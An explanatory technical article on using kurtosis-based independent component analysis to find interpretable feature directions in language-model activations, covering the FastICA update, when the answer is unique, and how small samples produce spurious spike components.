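# Finding interpretable features in neural networks with kurtosis-based independent component analysis, and how much data it takes

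## What is a feature in a neural network, and why look for it with kurtosis?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that searches a table of measurements for directions along which the distribution of values looks least like a bell curve. Engineers developed it to separate mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by the same pair of microphones. Some researchers now run it on the internal states of neural networks, hoping to find directions that match things a person can name, such as a citation style or video game jargon.

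ICA takes little compute, but its usefulness depends on whether the directions it finds are real properties of the network that a person can interpret, rather than artifacts of the sample, and on how many samples it needs to find them. In theory, the number of samples can grow as the second to fourth power of the dimension of the data, which runs from hundreds to many thousands in language models. Published studies nonetheless report interpretable directions from about a million samples or fewer.

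### Activations, directions and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it then holds a vector of d numbers for each token, called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer takes a token's vector as input and adds its output to it. The vector passed from layer to layer in this way is called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, an old and much studied OpenAI model, d is 768. Recording the activations of n tokens at one layer gives a table with n rows and d columns, which is the only data that independent component analysis (ICA) uses.

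A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The AI company Anthropic (2025) defines features more strictly, as interpretable building blocks "that the model uses in its computations". We can find a direction that tracks legal language by searching recorded activations, but we have to intervene on the network to learn whether later layers use that direction, as the stricter definition requires.

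Single neurons, the units inside a layer that each give one number per token, are a poor place to look for features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) explained that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore turned to directions, which are vectors of length one. The score of an activation x along a direction v is the inner product ⟨v, x⟩, a weighted sum of the coordinates of x that gives one number per token. If a direction carries a feature, the score is large on tokens where the feature is present and near some resting value elsewhere.

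The idea that features are directions is a contested assumption. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and got four different behaviours by adding it at four different lengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered well for one task but, when summed, steered for an unrelated one. He grants that linear methods often work. His experiments test vectors added from outside, whereas ICA analyses activations that arise from ordinary text, so his results are stronger evidence against using a direction to control a model than against using one to interpret its activations. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a direction means the same thing at every strength.

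### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these extra directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* traces the idea to work at Anthropic in 2022. Because the directions overlap slightly, the score along one includes small contributions from the others, which is called interference.

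The standard tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₘ(x)vₘ

Here b is a constant vector, m is usually several times d, and the strengths f are zero or positive. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises using many terms at once. Anthropic used a dictionary of this kind to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences, Hebrew text and nutrition statements.

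Dictionaries take a lot of data and computation to train, though. Liu and Han (2026) report in *ICA Lens* that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, contains hundreds of SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and that training them took roughly 20 pebibytes of saved activations and more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. For their own ICA fits, they used one million activations per layer.

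Researchers now dispute how much superposition real networks contain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

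Both results are about neurons, not the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, add that even with a perfect list of features, the network would write and read them through the narrow stream. Searching the stream for directions would therefore still be worthwhile even if the neurons were clean. If the stream holds more than d features, ICA cannot find them all, because it returns at most d components.

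### The kurtosis of a feature that is rarely on

Excess kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, distant values. For a variable X with mean μ and standard deviation σ it is

κ = E[(X − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

Subtracting 3 gives a Gaussian (bell-curve) variable a score of zero. Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta (2021) point out in *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data* that leaving out the 3, as some authors do, makes no difference to a search for the largest or smallest value.

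Take the simplest possible feature, which contributes 1 to the score on a share p of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The "on" tokens lie at distance 1 − p from the mean and the "off" tokens at distance p, so the average fourth power of the distance is p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴. This simplifies to p(1 − p)(1 − 3p(1 − p)). Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives

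κ = (1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

which for small p is close to 1/p.

| Share of tokens with the feature on | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 50% | −2 |
| 21% | about 0 |
| 10% | 5.1 |
| 1% | 95 |
| 0.1% | 995 |
| 0.01% | 9,995 |

At p = 0.001, an "on" token sits about 32 standard deviations from the mean, and the fourth power of that distance is about a million. Variation in the feature's strength raises the kurtosis further. If the feature has a random strength A when it is on, then for small p the excess kurtosis is about E[A⁴] / (p·E[A²]²) − 3. This is never less than 1/p − 3, because E[A⁴] is at least E[A²]². If the strengths follow an exponential distribution, the 1/p term becomes 6/p.

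Anything else that contributes to the score lowers its excess kurtosis. If a feature with excess kurtosis κ accounts for a share r of the variance along its direction, and the rest is independent Gaussian noise, the score has excess kurtosis r²κ. For a feature with κ = 995, this is about 10 if the feature supplies a tenth of the variance, but only 0.1 if it supplies a hundredth, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Interference from other features dilutes the kurtosis in much the same way.

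Principal component analysis (PCA), the older and more familiar way to pick directions, ranks them by variance. This tends to put rare features near the bottom of the list, whereas ranking by kurtosis puts them near the top. For example, a feature that is on for one token in a thousand has about 1/250 the variance of an equally strong feature that is on half the time.

### Why most directions look Gaussian

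High kurtosis is a useful sign of a feature because a random direction usually doesn't have it. A random direction overlaps a little with every feature and strongly with none, so the score along it is a sum of many small contributions. By the central limit theorem, such sums tend towards the bell curve.

In a toy case, 768 independent features of equal variance have directions at right angles to each other, and each feature is on for one token in a thousand. The excess kurtosis is 995 along a feature's own direction. Along a random direction it averages 3 × 995/770, or about 3.9, and with ten times as many features and dimensions it drops to about 0.4. The search for features has to be guided, because random directions almost never land near one. In 768 dimensions, the chance that a random direction has an overlap (absolute cosine) of even 0.5 with a given feature is below one in 10⁴⁰.

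Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved a much more general result that does not require the data to have features at all. They fixed the data points and drew the direction at random. If most of the points have about the same length, and most pairs of points are nearly at right angles, then most projections become approximately Gaussian as the dimension and the number of points grow. Meckes (2008), in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*, replaced the limit with bounds that hold for a given number of points in a given dimension.

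A cloud of data points can be far from Gaussian even when its projections onto a few arbitrary directions look Gaussian. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) offers this as an explanation for why, in practice, the Gaussian is often an accurate model for data in one, two or three dimensions but very rarely for data in many. So a bell-shaped histogram along a few arbitrary directions isn't evidence that a layer lacks structure.

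Language models violate the condition on lengths, because transformers produce rare activations of very large norm. When the lengths vary, most projections instead approach a scale mixture, which is a blend of Gaussians of different widths. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) establishes that the conditions for this are necessary as well as sufficient. A scale mixture has positive excess kurtosis in every direction. If one activation in a thousand is ten times as long as the others and the data have no other structure, every direction has an excess kurtosis of about 24, even though none corresponds to a feature. Liu and Han rescale every activation to unit length before fitting. On the rescaled data, they found that random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE directions were less so, and ICA directions were the least Gaussian.

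*Projection pursuit for discrete data* (2008), which Diaconis co-wrote, argues that if most projections of most data sets are about the same, the projections special to a particular data set are those far from Gaussian. In a neural network, a strongly non-Gaussian direction is therefore a candidate feature, and the tokens that score highest on it are worth examining.

### Projection pursuit and blind source separation

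The idea predates language models. In early 1972, the statistician John Tukey spent four months at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, where he conceived PRIM-9, a program for rotating clouds of data points on a screen in up to nine dimensions. Friedman and Stuetzle recall in *John W. Tukey's Work on Interactive Graphics* that users grew tired and frustrated when new views were slow to come. Friedman and Tukey (1974) addressed this with an automatic search called projection pursuit, published in *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis*. The program scored each view by how structured it looked, then adjusted the view until the score reached a peak.

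Their index multiplied the overall spread of the projected points by a measure of how tightly the points bunched together locally. Jones and Sibson (1987), in *What is Projection Pursuit?*, showed that the bunching term is lowest for a density shaped like a parabola, so the search favored any departure from a parabola. They preferred to define an uninteresting projection first and then look for departures from it. For this they chose the Gaussian, which has the greatest entropy of all densities with a given variance. Entropy was slow to compute, so they approximated it with (κ₃² + κ₄²/4)/12, where κ₃ is the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, and κ₄ is the excess kurtosis.

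Huber's *Projection Pursuit* (1985) had surveyed the field from a similar standpoint, and Radojicic and colleagues credit him with the field's standard maxim, "Gaussianity is noise". Tukey had limited sympathy for this formal work. According to Friedman and Stuetzle, he felt it distracted from the real goal of uncovering interesting views.

Researchers in signal processing arrived at the same criterion while working on blind source separation, the problem of recovering original signals from recordings that mix them, without knowing the signals or the mixing proportions. A mixture of independent voices is usually closer to Gaussian than each voice alone, so the least Gaussian combinations of the recordings are good guesses at the voices. ICA grew out of this work and assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources. Under that assumption, a direction is right or wrong depending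 on whether it recovers a source, whereas projection pursuit only ranks directions by how interesting they are.

### Non-Gaussian does not mean interpretable

Jones and Sibson acknowledged that a departure from the Gaussian may not be interesting. Their main example was a set of 74 flea beetles from three species, with six measurements of each beetle. Without using the species labels, the search found directions that separated one species, then a second, then (less cleanly) the third. It also stopped at a direction that only picked out two possible outliers, and at another that they called "simply not very interesting". The most useful single direction, which separates all three species at once, had a comparatively low index and was far from any peak.

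The usual rule of thumb, as Radojicic and colleagues give it, is that minimising kurtosis finds clusters of roughly equal size and maximising it finds outliers. Ranking directions by kurtosis alone can therefore put a glitch in the data above a concept. By the on/off formula, a direction that isolates one token in a million has an excess kurtosis of about a million, a thousand times that of a feature that is on for one token in a thousand.

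A search for high kurtosis can also miss good features. A feature that is either on or off, and is on for 21% of tokens, has an excess kurtosis of about zero, the same as a Gaussian, although its distribution looks nothing like a bell curve. A feature that varies smoothly from token to token may be close to Gaussian. Kurtosis favours rare features, and the case for using it on language models rests on the belief that many of their features are rare.

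The excess kurtosis of every possible direction depends on the averages of all products of four coordinates. The six beetle measurements have 126 distinct averages of this kind. The 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small have about 14.6 billion, while a million recorded activations contain only 768 million numbers. A kurtosis search doesn't need to compute all these averages separately, but every value it compares depends on them.

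## How does independent component analysis work, and when is its answer unique?

If the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, as ICA assumes, kurtosis peaks at exactly the directions that recover the individual sources, and a short algorithm can find those directions.

### The mixing model

When two microphones record two voices, each records a weighted sum of them, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker. If we knew the weights, we could separate the voices with ordinary algebra, as Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) point out in *Independent Component Analysis*, the standard tutorial on the method. ICA has to find both the weights and the voices from the recordings alone.

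The general model is

x = As = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … (one term for each of d sources)

Here x is an activation with the mean subtracted. The sources s₁, s₂, … are hidden numbers that change from one activation to the next. The mixing matrix A is a fixed d × d matrix with columns a₁, a₂, …. In a language model, sⱼ would be the strength of feature j on a token, and aⱼ would be its direction in activation space. The sum resembles the one a sparse autoencoder computes, but it has exactly d terms, and the strengths can be negative.

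The model requires the sources to be independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. This is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of two numbers that take the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. They have zero correlation, yet whenever one is nonzero the other is zero. The basic model also requires A to be invertible, with as many sources as dimensions. Superposition would violate this requirement.

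If we knew A, we could recover the sources as s = A⁻¹x. Each source therefore has two directions, which generally differ. Its writing direction is the column of A along which it contributes to the activation, and its reading direction is the row of A⁻¹ that turns an activation into the source's score. Liu and Han use the reading directions to score tokens, and the writing directions to compare components with SAE features and to edit activations.

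### Whitening leaves only a rotation

ICA programs usually begin by whitening the data. Let C be the covariance matrix of x, with its eigenvectors in the columns of E and its eigenvalues on the diagonal of D. The whitened data are

z = C^(−1/2) x = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ x

ZCA whitening rotates the data onto their principal components, divides each component by its standard deviation, and rotates the data back. The whitened data have variance 1 in every direction, so their coordinates are uncorrelated.

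Whitening also simplifies the mixing matrix. The whitened data are z = Bs, where B = C^(−1/2)A. The sources are uncorrelated, and we can give each a variance of 1 by moving its scale into the matching column of A. The covariance of z is then BBᵀ, and whitening makes it the identity, so BBᵀ = I. This means that the columns of B have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so the only unknown left is a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

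An arbitrary d × d matrix has d² unknowns, while a rotation has d(d − 1)/2. At the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, whitening cuts the unknowns from 589,824 to 294,528. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001) therefore describe whitening as half of ICA in their textbook *Independent Component Analysis*.

PCA can whiten the data, but it can't find the rotation that recovers the independent components. Whitened data still has an identity covariance after any rotation, so variances and correlations alone can't distinguish the right rotation from a wrong one. ICA therefore needs another statistic, such as kurtosis.

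Whitening gives every direction the same variance, which removes the disadvantage that rare features have under PCA. It also raises the relative variance of directions that originally held little except noise. Hyvärinen and Oja suggest discarding the directions with the smallest eigenvalues at this stage, which often reduces noise and helps prevent overlearning, where the model fits chance patterns in the sample.

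Below, x is the whitened data and A is the remaining rotation. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so each source's reading and writing directions are the same in the whitened coordinates. They differ again when we return to the original coordinates.

### The kurtosis of a mixture

Take any direction u of length one, and let qⱼ = aⱼ·u be its inner product with source direction j. The score along u is then

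u·x = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + …

and the squares of the q's add up to 1, because the source directions are at right angles and span the whole space.

Excess kurtosis depends on the average fourth power of this sum. When we multiply out the fourth power, most terms contain some source raised only to the first power. Those terms average to zero, because the sources are independent and have mean zero. Two kinds of term survive: the fourth powers qⱼ⁴sⱼ⁴, and the products qᵢ²qⱼ²sᵢ²sⱼ², which appear six times for each pair of sources. Since E[sⱼ⁴] = κⱼ + 3, where κⱼ is the excess kurtosis of source j, and E[sᵢ²sⱼ²] = 1,

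E[(u·x)⁴] = Σ κⱼqⱼ⁴ + 3 Σ qⱼ⁴ + 6 Σ qᵢ²qⱼ²

with the last sum running over pairs. The last two terms together equal 3(Σ qⱼ²)², which is 3. Subtracting 3 to get the excess kurtosis leaves

κ(u·x) = Σ κⱼ (aⱼ·u)⁴

Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, derive the same identity using a family of statistics called cumulants. For data with unit variance, the fourth-order cumulant is the excess kurtosis. The formula has no cross terms because the cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their cumulants.

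Because each source's contribution to a direction's kurtosis is scaled by the fourth power of their overlap, small overlaps add almost nothing. In 768 dimensions, a typical random direction has an overlap of about 0.036 with any given source, so even a source with a kurtosis of 995 adds only about 0.002 to that direction's kurtosis.

To find the peaks, let tⱼ = qⱼ² be the share of u that belongs to source j. The shares are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the kurtosis is Σ κⱼtⱼ². Suppose every κⱼ is positive. If u is split between two sources, the kurtosis follows an upward-opening parabola as share moves from one to the other. Moving share one way or the other therefore raises the kurtosis, so no split direction is a peak. Each pure source direction is a peak, because moving a small share ε away from source j lowers the kurtosis by about 2εκⱼ.

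If some sources have positive kurtosis and others negative, the same result holds for the absolute value of the kurtosis, provided that no source has a kurtosis of zero. With unlimited data, a search for peaks in this absolute value can end only at a source direction aⱼ or its mirror image −aⱼ, but in a finite sample, noise adds false peaks. Auddy and Yuan describe the source directions as the complete list of kurtosis's local optima, which is strictly true only of the peaks in absolute value. If all the sources have positive kurtosis, the kurtosis also has a minimum between them that isn't a source.

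### A two-source example

Take two independent on/off features. The first is on for 1% of tokens and has an excess kurtosis of 95, and the second is on for 10% and has an excess kurtosis of 5.1. If u makes an angle θ with the first source, then

κ(u·x) = 95 cos⁴θ + 5.1 sin⁴θ

| Angle from the first source | Overlap with the first source | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 95.0 |
| 15° | 0.97 | 82.7 |
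| 30° | 0.87 | 53.8 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 25.0 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 8.8 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 4.9 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 5.1 |

Both sources are peaks, but the second is slight. The curve falls to a minimum of about 4.84 near 77° and rises only to 5.1 at 90°. A search that always moves uphill finds the second source only if it starts within about 13° of it, and otherwise ends at the first. So most searches can end at a strongly non-Gaussian feature, even though a weaker one is just as real.

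The excess kurtoses of the two features can also cancel. If the second feature is on for half of the tokens instead, its excess kurtosis is −2, and the curve crosses zero at about 69°. The score in that direction has the same kurtosis as a Gaussian, although neither feature is Gaussian.

### The FastICA update

We could look for a peak by repeatedly taking small steps uphill, but the step size is hard to choose and progress is slow. Hyvärinen and Oja (1997), in *A Fast Fixed-Point Algorithm for Independent Component Analysis*, introduced a faster method, FastICA. It starts from a direction w, usually random, and repeats two steps until w stops turning:

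w⁺ = E[x g(w·x)] − E[g′(w·x)] w

w = w⁺ / ‖w⁺‖

Here G is the contrast function, whose average measures non-Gaussianity, and g and g′ are its first and second derivatives. In practice, the program replaces each E with a sample average. It ignores the sign of w when checking for convergence, because w and −w define the same component.

The FastICA update comes from Newton's method, which uses curvature to determine each step, so there is no step size to choose. At an optimum on the unit sphere, the gradient E[x g(w·x)] must point along w, since otherwise turning w would improve the result. Solving this condition with Newton's method would normally require inverting a d × d matrix at every step, and that matrix contains the average of xxᵀg′(w·x). FastICA approximates this average as the average of xxᵀ, which is the identity for whitened data, times the average of g′(w·x). The matrix then becomes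 a multiple of the identity, so inverting it only requires dividing by a number.

In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) call the two parts of the update the gradient term and the regularisation term. The gradient term averages the activations, giving most weight to those with large scores. For purely Gaussian data it equals E[g′(w·x)]w, so the two terms cancel. The regularisation term therefore removes what Gaussian data would have produced and leaves the non-Gaussian part.

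With the fourth power as contrast, we can work out that remainder exactly. Scaling G to y⁴/4 gives g(y) = y³, and the update becomes w⁺ = E[x(w·x)³] − 3w. The same expansion as before gives

E[x(w·x)³] = Σ κⱼqⱼ³aⱼ + 3w

and so

w⁺ = Σ κⱼqⱼ³aⱼ

Now suppose that only one direction v is non-Gaussian, with excess kurtosis κ, and that w has overlap α with it. If we choose the sign of v so that its inner product with w is positive, the update with unlimited data is w⁺ = κα³v. This points exactly along v however small α is, so a single step finds the source.

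The strength of the signal is κα³. At a typical random start in 768 dimensions, α is about 0.036, so for κ = 995 the update has a length of only about 0.047. In a finite sample, random errors in the averages can obscure such a small update, which is why the search can need so much data.

Without the regularisation term, the same step would give 3w plus a vector of length 0.047, and the overlap would rise only from 0.036 to about 0.052. Ricci and colleagues proved a version of this for a model with one non-Gaussian direction in Gaussian noise. As the dimension grows, one step on unlimited data recovers the direction almost perfectly with the term, but without it the overlap stays at the scale of a random guess. Their result holds for the fourth power and the other usual contrasts. The term was originally meant to speed up convergence, but their proof shows that the algorithm also needs it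 to leave a random start.

With several sources, each step cubes the inner products and multiplies them by the kurtoses, so the leading source soon outweighs the rest. In the two-source example, a search that starts 60° from the stronger source moves to 15.6° and then to 0.07°. One that starts at 75° takes longer, moving to 70.3°, 49.4°, 4.9° and then 0.002°. One that starts at 80° converges to the weaker source instead. Once w is close to a source, each new error is roughly proportional to the cube of the last, which is called cubic convergence.

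Other contrasts guarantee cubic convergence only for sources with symmetric distributions, and quadratic convergence otherwise. A feature that is rarely on has a highly asymmetric distribution, so the quadratic guarantee is the one that applies to language models. Quadratic convergence is still fast. In a simulation with ten sources, Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja found that ordinary gradient methods needed about 20 to 50 times as much computation as FastICA.

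### Fitting many components

Repeating the search from new random starts would tend to find the same strong sources again. Whitening makes it possible to avoid this, because the source directions are at right angles in whitened coordinates.

Deflation finds the components one at a time. After every update to w, it subtracts w's projections onto the directions already found, then rescales w to length one. *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2014) shows that the components would come out in order of absolute kurtosis if each search found the highest remaining peak. A real search may stop at a lower peak, so the order isn't a reliable ranking. Deflation also passes errors on, because every later direction must be at right angles to the first one found, even if that one is slightly wrong.

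Parallel fitting, also called symmetric fitting, updates all the directions at once. It stacks them as the rows of a matrix W and replaces W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W after each round, which puts them back at right angles without favouring any of them. This spreads the errors across the directions and suits hardware that handles large matrices quickly, but it makes convergence harder to judge. Liu and Han found that a standard run can reject a whole layer even when most of its directions have converged. One of their remedies is to refit with fewer components.

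Either way, the components have exactly zero correlation on the data used for the fit. The procedure forces this, so it isn't evidence that the network's own features are uncorrelated.

### Fourth power, log-cosh and the Gaussian-shaped contrast

In practice, a single outlier can dominate a kurtosis estimate because kurtosis uses the fourth power of each value. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of 1,000 values with mean 0 and variance 1, one of which equals 10. That value contributes 10⁴/1,000 = 10 to the average fourth power, so the excess kurtosis is at least 10 − 3 = 7 whatever the other 999 values are.

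In *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen showed that almost any error function can serve as a contrast, including ones that are robust to outliers. Two have become standard alternatives to the fourth power. One is G(y) = log cosh(ay)/a, with a constant a between 1 and 2, which grows roughly like |y| when |y| is large. The other is G(y) = −exp(−y²/2), an upside-down bell curve that flattens out completely when |y| is large.

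A single observation's influence on the fitted direction depends mainly on y·g(y), where y is the observation's score. The table gives this quantity for a = 1.

| Score, in standard deviations | Fourth power | Log-cosh | Gaussian-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 81 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 | about 0 |
| 32 | about 1,000,000 | 32 | about 0 |

No contrast function fully protects against outliers. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that a very long vector almost at right angles to w can still have a large influence. Their analysis also assumes that the whitening step is robust, but ordinary whitening is not, because covariances depend on squared values. Both weaknesses matter for transformers, which occasionally produce extremely long activation vectors.

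A rare feature is active on tokens far from the mean, which a robust contrast gives less weight. The contrast can still detect the feature because it also depends on how tightly the remaining tokens cluster. The next table compares the contrasts on pure on/off features. For the second and third contrasts, it shows the average of G minus its average for a Gaussian variable, so zero means that the feature looks Gaussian.

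| Share of tokens with the feature on | Excess kurtosis | Log-cosh | Gaussian-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| 21% | about 0 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 5.1 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| 1% | 95 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| 0.1% | 995 | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| One in a million | about 1,000,000 | −0.37 | −0.29 |

Kurtosis rises without limit as a feature becomes rarer, whereas log-cosh and the other robust contrast level off. Kurtosis scores a direction that isolates one outlier token in a million a thousand times higher than a feature that is on for one token in a thousand, while log-cosh scores it only slightly higher. However, all three contrasts give a feature that is on for 21% of tokens almost the same score as a Gaussian.

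Statistical theory also favours log-cosh for rare features. The estimate varies least when the contrast is the logarithm of the source's probability density, which grows more slowly than a square for heavy-tailed sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore recommend kurtosis only when the sources have negative excess kurtosis and the data have no outliers, whereas rare features have positive excess kurtosis. In their simulation with ten heavy-tailed sources and no outliers, the log-cosh versions of FastICA were the most accurate, and the kurtosis version was clearly worse, especially with deflation.

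Much of the work described as kurtosis-based ICA therefore fits log-cosh instead of maximising kurtosis, and computes kurtosis afterwards as a diagnostic. Liu and Han, for example, fit their language-model components with log-cosh and then use the scores to analyse non-Gaussianity. Log-cosh is also the default for FastICA in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. Musil and Mareček (2022) ran this version of FastICA on word vectors in *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*.

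If the ICA model holds, log-cosh and kurtosis normally both have optima at the sources, so the choice of contrast mainly affects the accuracy of the estimates. If the model doesn't hold, the two contrasts can have optima in different directions. A high-kurtosis component from a log-cosh fit may then not be at a peak of kurtosis, and exact results for the fourth power, such as the κα³ formula, apply to it only approximately.

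### When the answer is unique

No version of ICA can separate Gaussian sources from one another. The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with unit variance is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the pair leaves the distribution unchanged. After whitening, the only unknown is a rotation, and no amount of data can identify it.

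One source can be Gaussian, because its direction is the only one left once we have found all the others. Auddy and Yuan cite Comon's 1994 paper for the general theorem that the mixing matrix is unique, apart from the sign, scale and order of its columns, if at most one source is Gaussian. If we require the sources to be only uncorrelated, not necessarily independent, we can write the same data as a mixture in infinitely many ways.

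The three remaining freedoms are mostly harmless:

- **Scale.** Doubling a source and halving its column leaves the data unchanged, so programs fix the variance of each source at 1. A component's score therefore gives a feature's strength relative to its usual variation, not the size of its contribution to the activation.
- **Sign.** Reversing both a source and its column also changes nothing. Musil and Mareček resolve this by looking at the words for which a component is the largest in absolute value, and flipping the component if its average over those words is negative.
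- **Order.** The sum is the same whichever source comes first, so "component 12" in one run may be component 300 in another.

If several sources are Gaussian and the rest are not, ICA can still recover all the non-Gaussian ones. The Gaussian sources span a subspace in which every set of perpendicular directions fits the data equally well. In a 768-dimensional layer with 200 non-Gaussian features and Gaussian noise elsewhere, ICA could uniquely determine only the 200 feature directions, and the other 568 would be arbitrary within their subspace. FastICA returns as many components as the user requests, up to the dimension of the data, so a full run would return all 768. Musil and Mareček warn that some components from such a run may contain only noise.

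Separating sources by kurtosis alone requires a stricter condition. According to *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis*, at most one source may have an excess kurtosis of zero, whether or not that source is Gaussian. Two on/off features that are each on for about 21% of tokens would violate this condition. Every direction in the plane they span has an excess kurtosis of zero, so a kurtosis search can't separate them, even though the theorem guarantees a unique answer.

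All these guarantees assume that independent sources produced the data. ICA programs don't test this assumption, and they return directions even when it is false. Hyvärinen and Oja note that the output is then a set of projection pursuit directions. Hyvärinen and colleagues compared several ICA algorithms on magnetic recordings of brain activity, where the true sources are unknown, and found that none was best at separating every type of signal. They recommend running more than one algorithm on difficult real data, because each may reveal different components.

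## How small a sample makes pure noise look like a feature?

With unlimited data, the absolute kurtosis peaks only at the true sources. An ICA program has only n activations, so it maximizes the sample kurtosis instead. In a small sample, the highest peak can lie along a direction where the population is Gaussian.

### A direction through one activation

Suppose the activations are pure noise, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in each of d dimensions. The true excess kurtosis is zero in every direction. Let u be the direction of any one of these activations.

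The average squared length of a whitened activation is d, because each of the d coordinates has variance 1. In many dimensions, nearly all Gaussian activations have about this length. The chosen activation lies exactly along u, so its score is its full length, about √d. The other activations are unrelated to u. Their scores follow a bell curve, and their average fourth power is 3. Over the whole sample, the average fourth power is therefore about

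(√d)⁴/n + 3 = d²/n + 3

Subtracting 3 leaves a sample excess kurtosis of about d²/n. At the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, this gives the following values.

| Number of activations | Excess kurtosis through one activation | On/off feature with the same kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 590 | on for 0.17% of tokens |
| 10,000 | 59 | on for 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 5.9 | on for 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 | on for 19% |
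| 10,000,000 | 0.06 | on for 21% |

The top row needs a small correction. Whitening makes the variance along u exactly 1, and with only 1,000 activations, the chosen activation accounts for 77% of it. The other scores must therefore be closer to zero, and the kurtosis is about 587.

An ordinary significance test would treat a kurtosis of 0.59 as highly significant. For a direction fixed in advance, the sample kurtosis of a million Gaussian values has a standard error of √(24/n), or about 0.005, so 0.59 is about 120 standard errors from zero. The test fails here because we chose the direction after looking at the data. Every activation supplies such a direction, and an optimiser can adjust any of them to raise the kurtosis further, so the highest kurtosis that noise can produce is at least d²/n.

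FastICA also tends to stay at such a direction. If it uses the fourth power as its contrast on a million activations, and w points at one of them, that activation adds a vector of length 0.59 along w to the next update. Random errors from the other 999,999 add a perpendicular vector of length about √(6d/n), or 0.07, so the update turns w by only about 7°.

### Spikes and bumps

Signal-processing researchers ran into this problem long before anyone applied ICA to language models. In *Spikes and bumps*, Hyvärinen, Särelä and Vigário (1999) mixed three signals with positive kurtosis, each 500 time points long, into 500 recordings and added a very small amount of noise to each recording. They then used PCA to reduce the recordings to k dimensions before running ICA. The one-point formula becomes k²/500 in this case, which matches what they saw.

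| Dimensions kept | k²/500 | What ICA returned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | all three signals |
| 50 | 5 | the signals, but noisier |
| 400 | 320 | isolated spikes |

Each spike was a component with one large value and the rest near zero, which is what projecting the data onto a direction through a single data point produces. The three signals were still in the data at 400 dimensions, but whitening had scaled the tiny noise in the other 397 dimensions up to the same variance as the signals. The spikes in that noise were less Gaussian than the signals.

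The extreme case is a sample with as many time points as dimensions. We can then choose a mixing matrix that explains the recordings with almost any sources we like. The sources with the highest kurtosis have one nonzero value each, so maximizing kurtosis gives nearly the same result whatever the data.

The same researchers then smoothed the recordings with a moving average over ten time points and again kept 50 dimensions. ICA no longer found any of the three signals and returned broad bumps instead of spikes. Smoothing makes neighbouring time points nearly equal, so the sample contains fewer independent values than time points. If ten data points are near copies of each other, all ten have a score of about √d along their shared direction, and the sample kurtosis there rises to about 10d²/n.

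Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, reproduced both artefacts, spikes and bumps, in artificial signals and in magnetic recordings of the brain. They traced spikes to short samples or considerable noise. They considered bumps the more severe problem and linked them to signals with a 1/f spectrum, in which slow fluctuations carry most of the power. In their view, bumps can't be removed within the strict ICA model, so they suggested modelling more of the data's structure.

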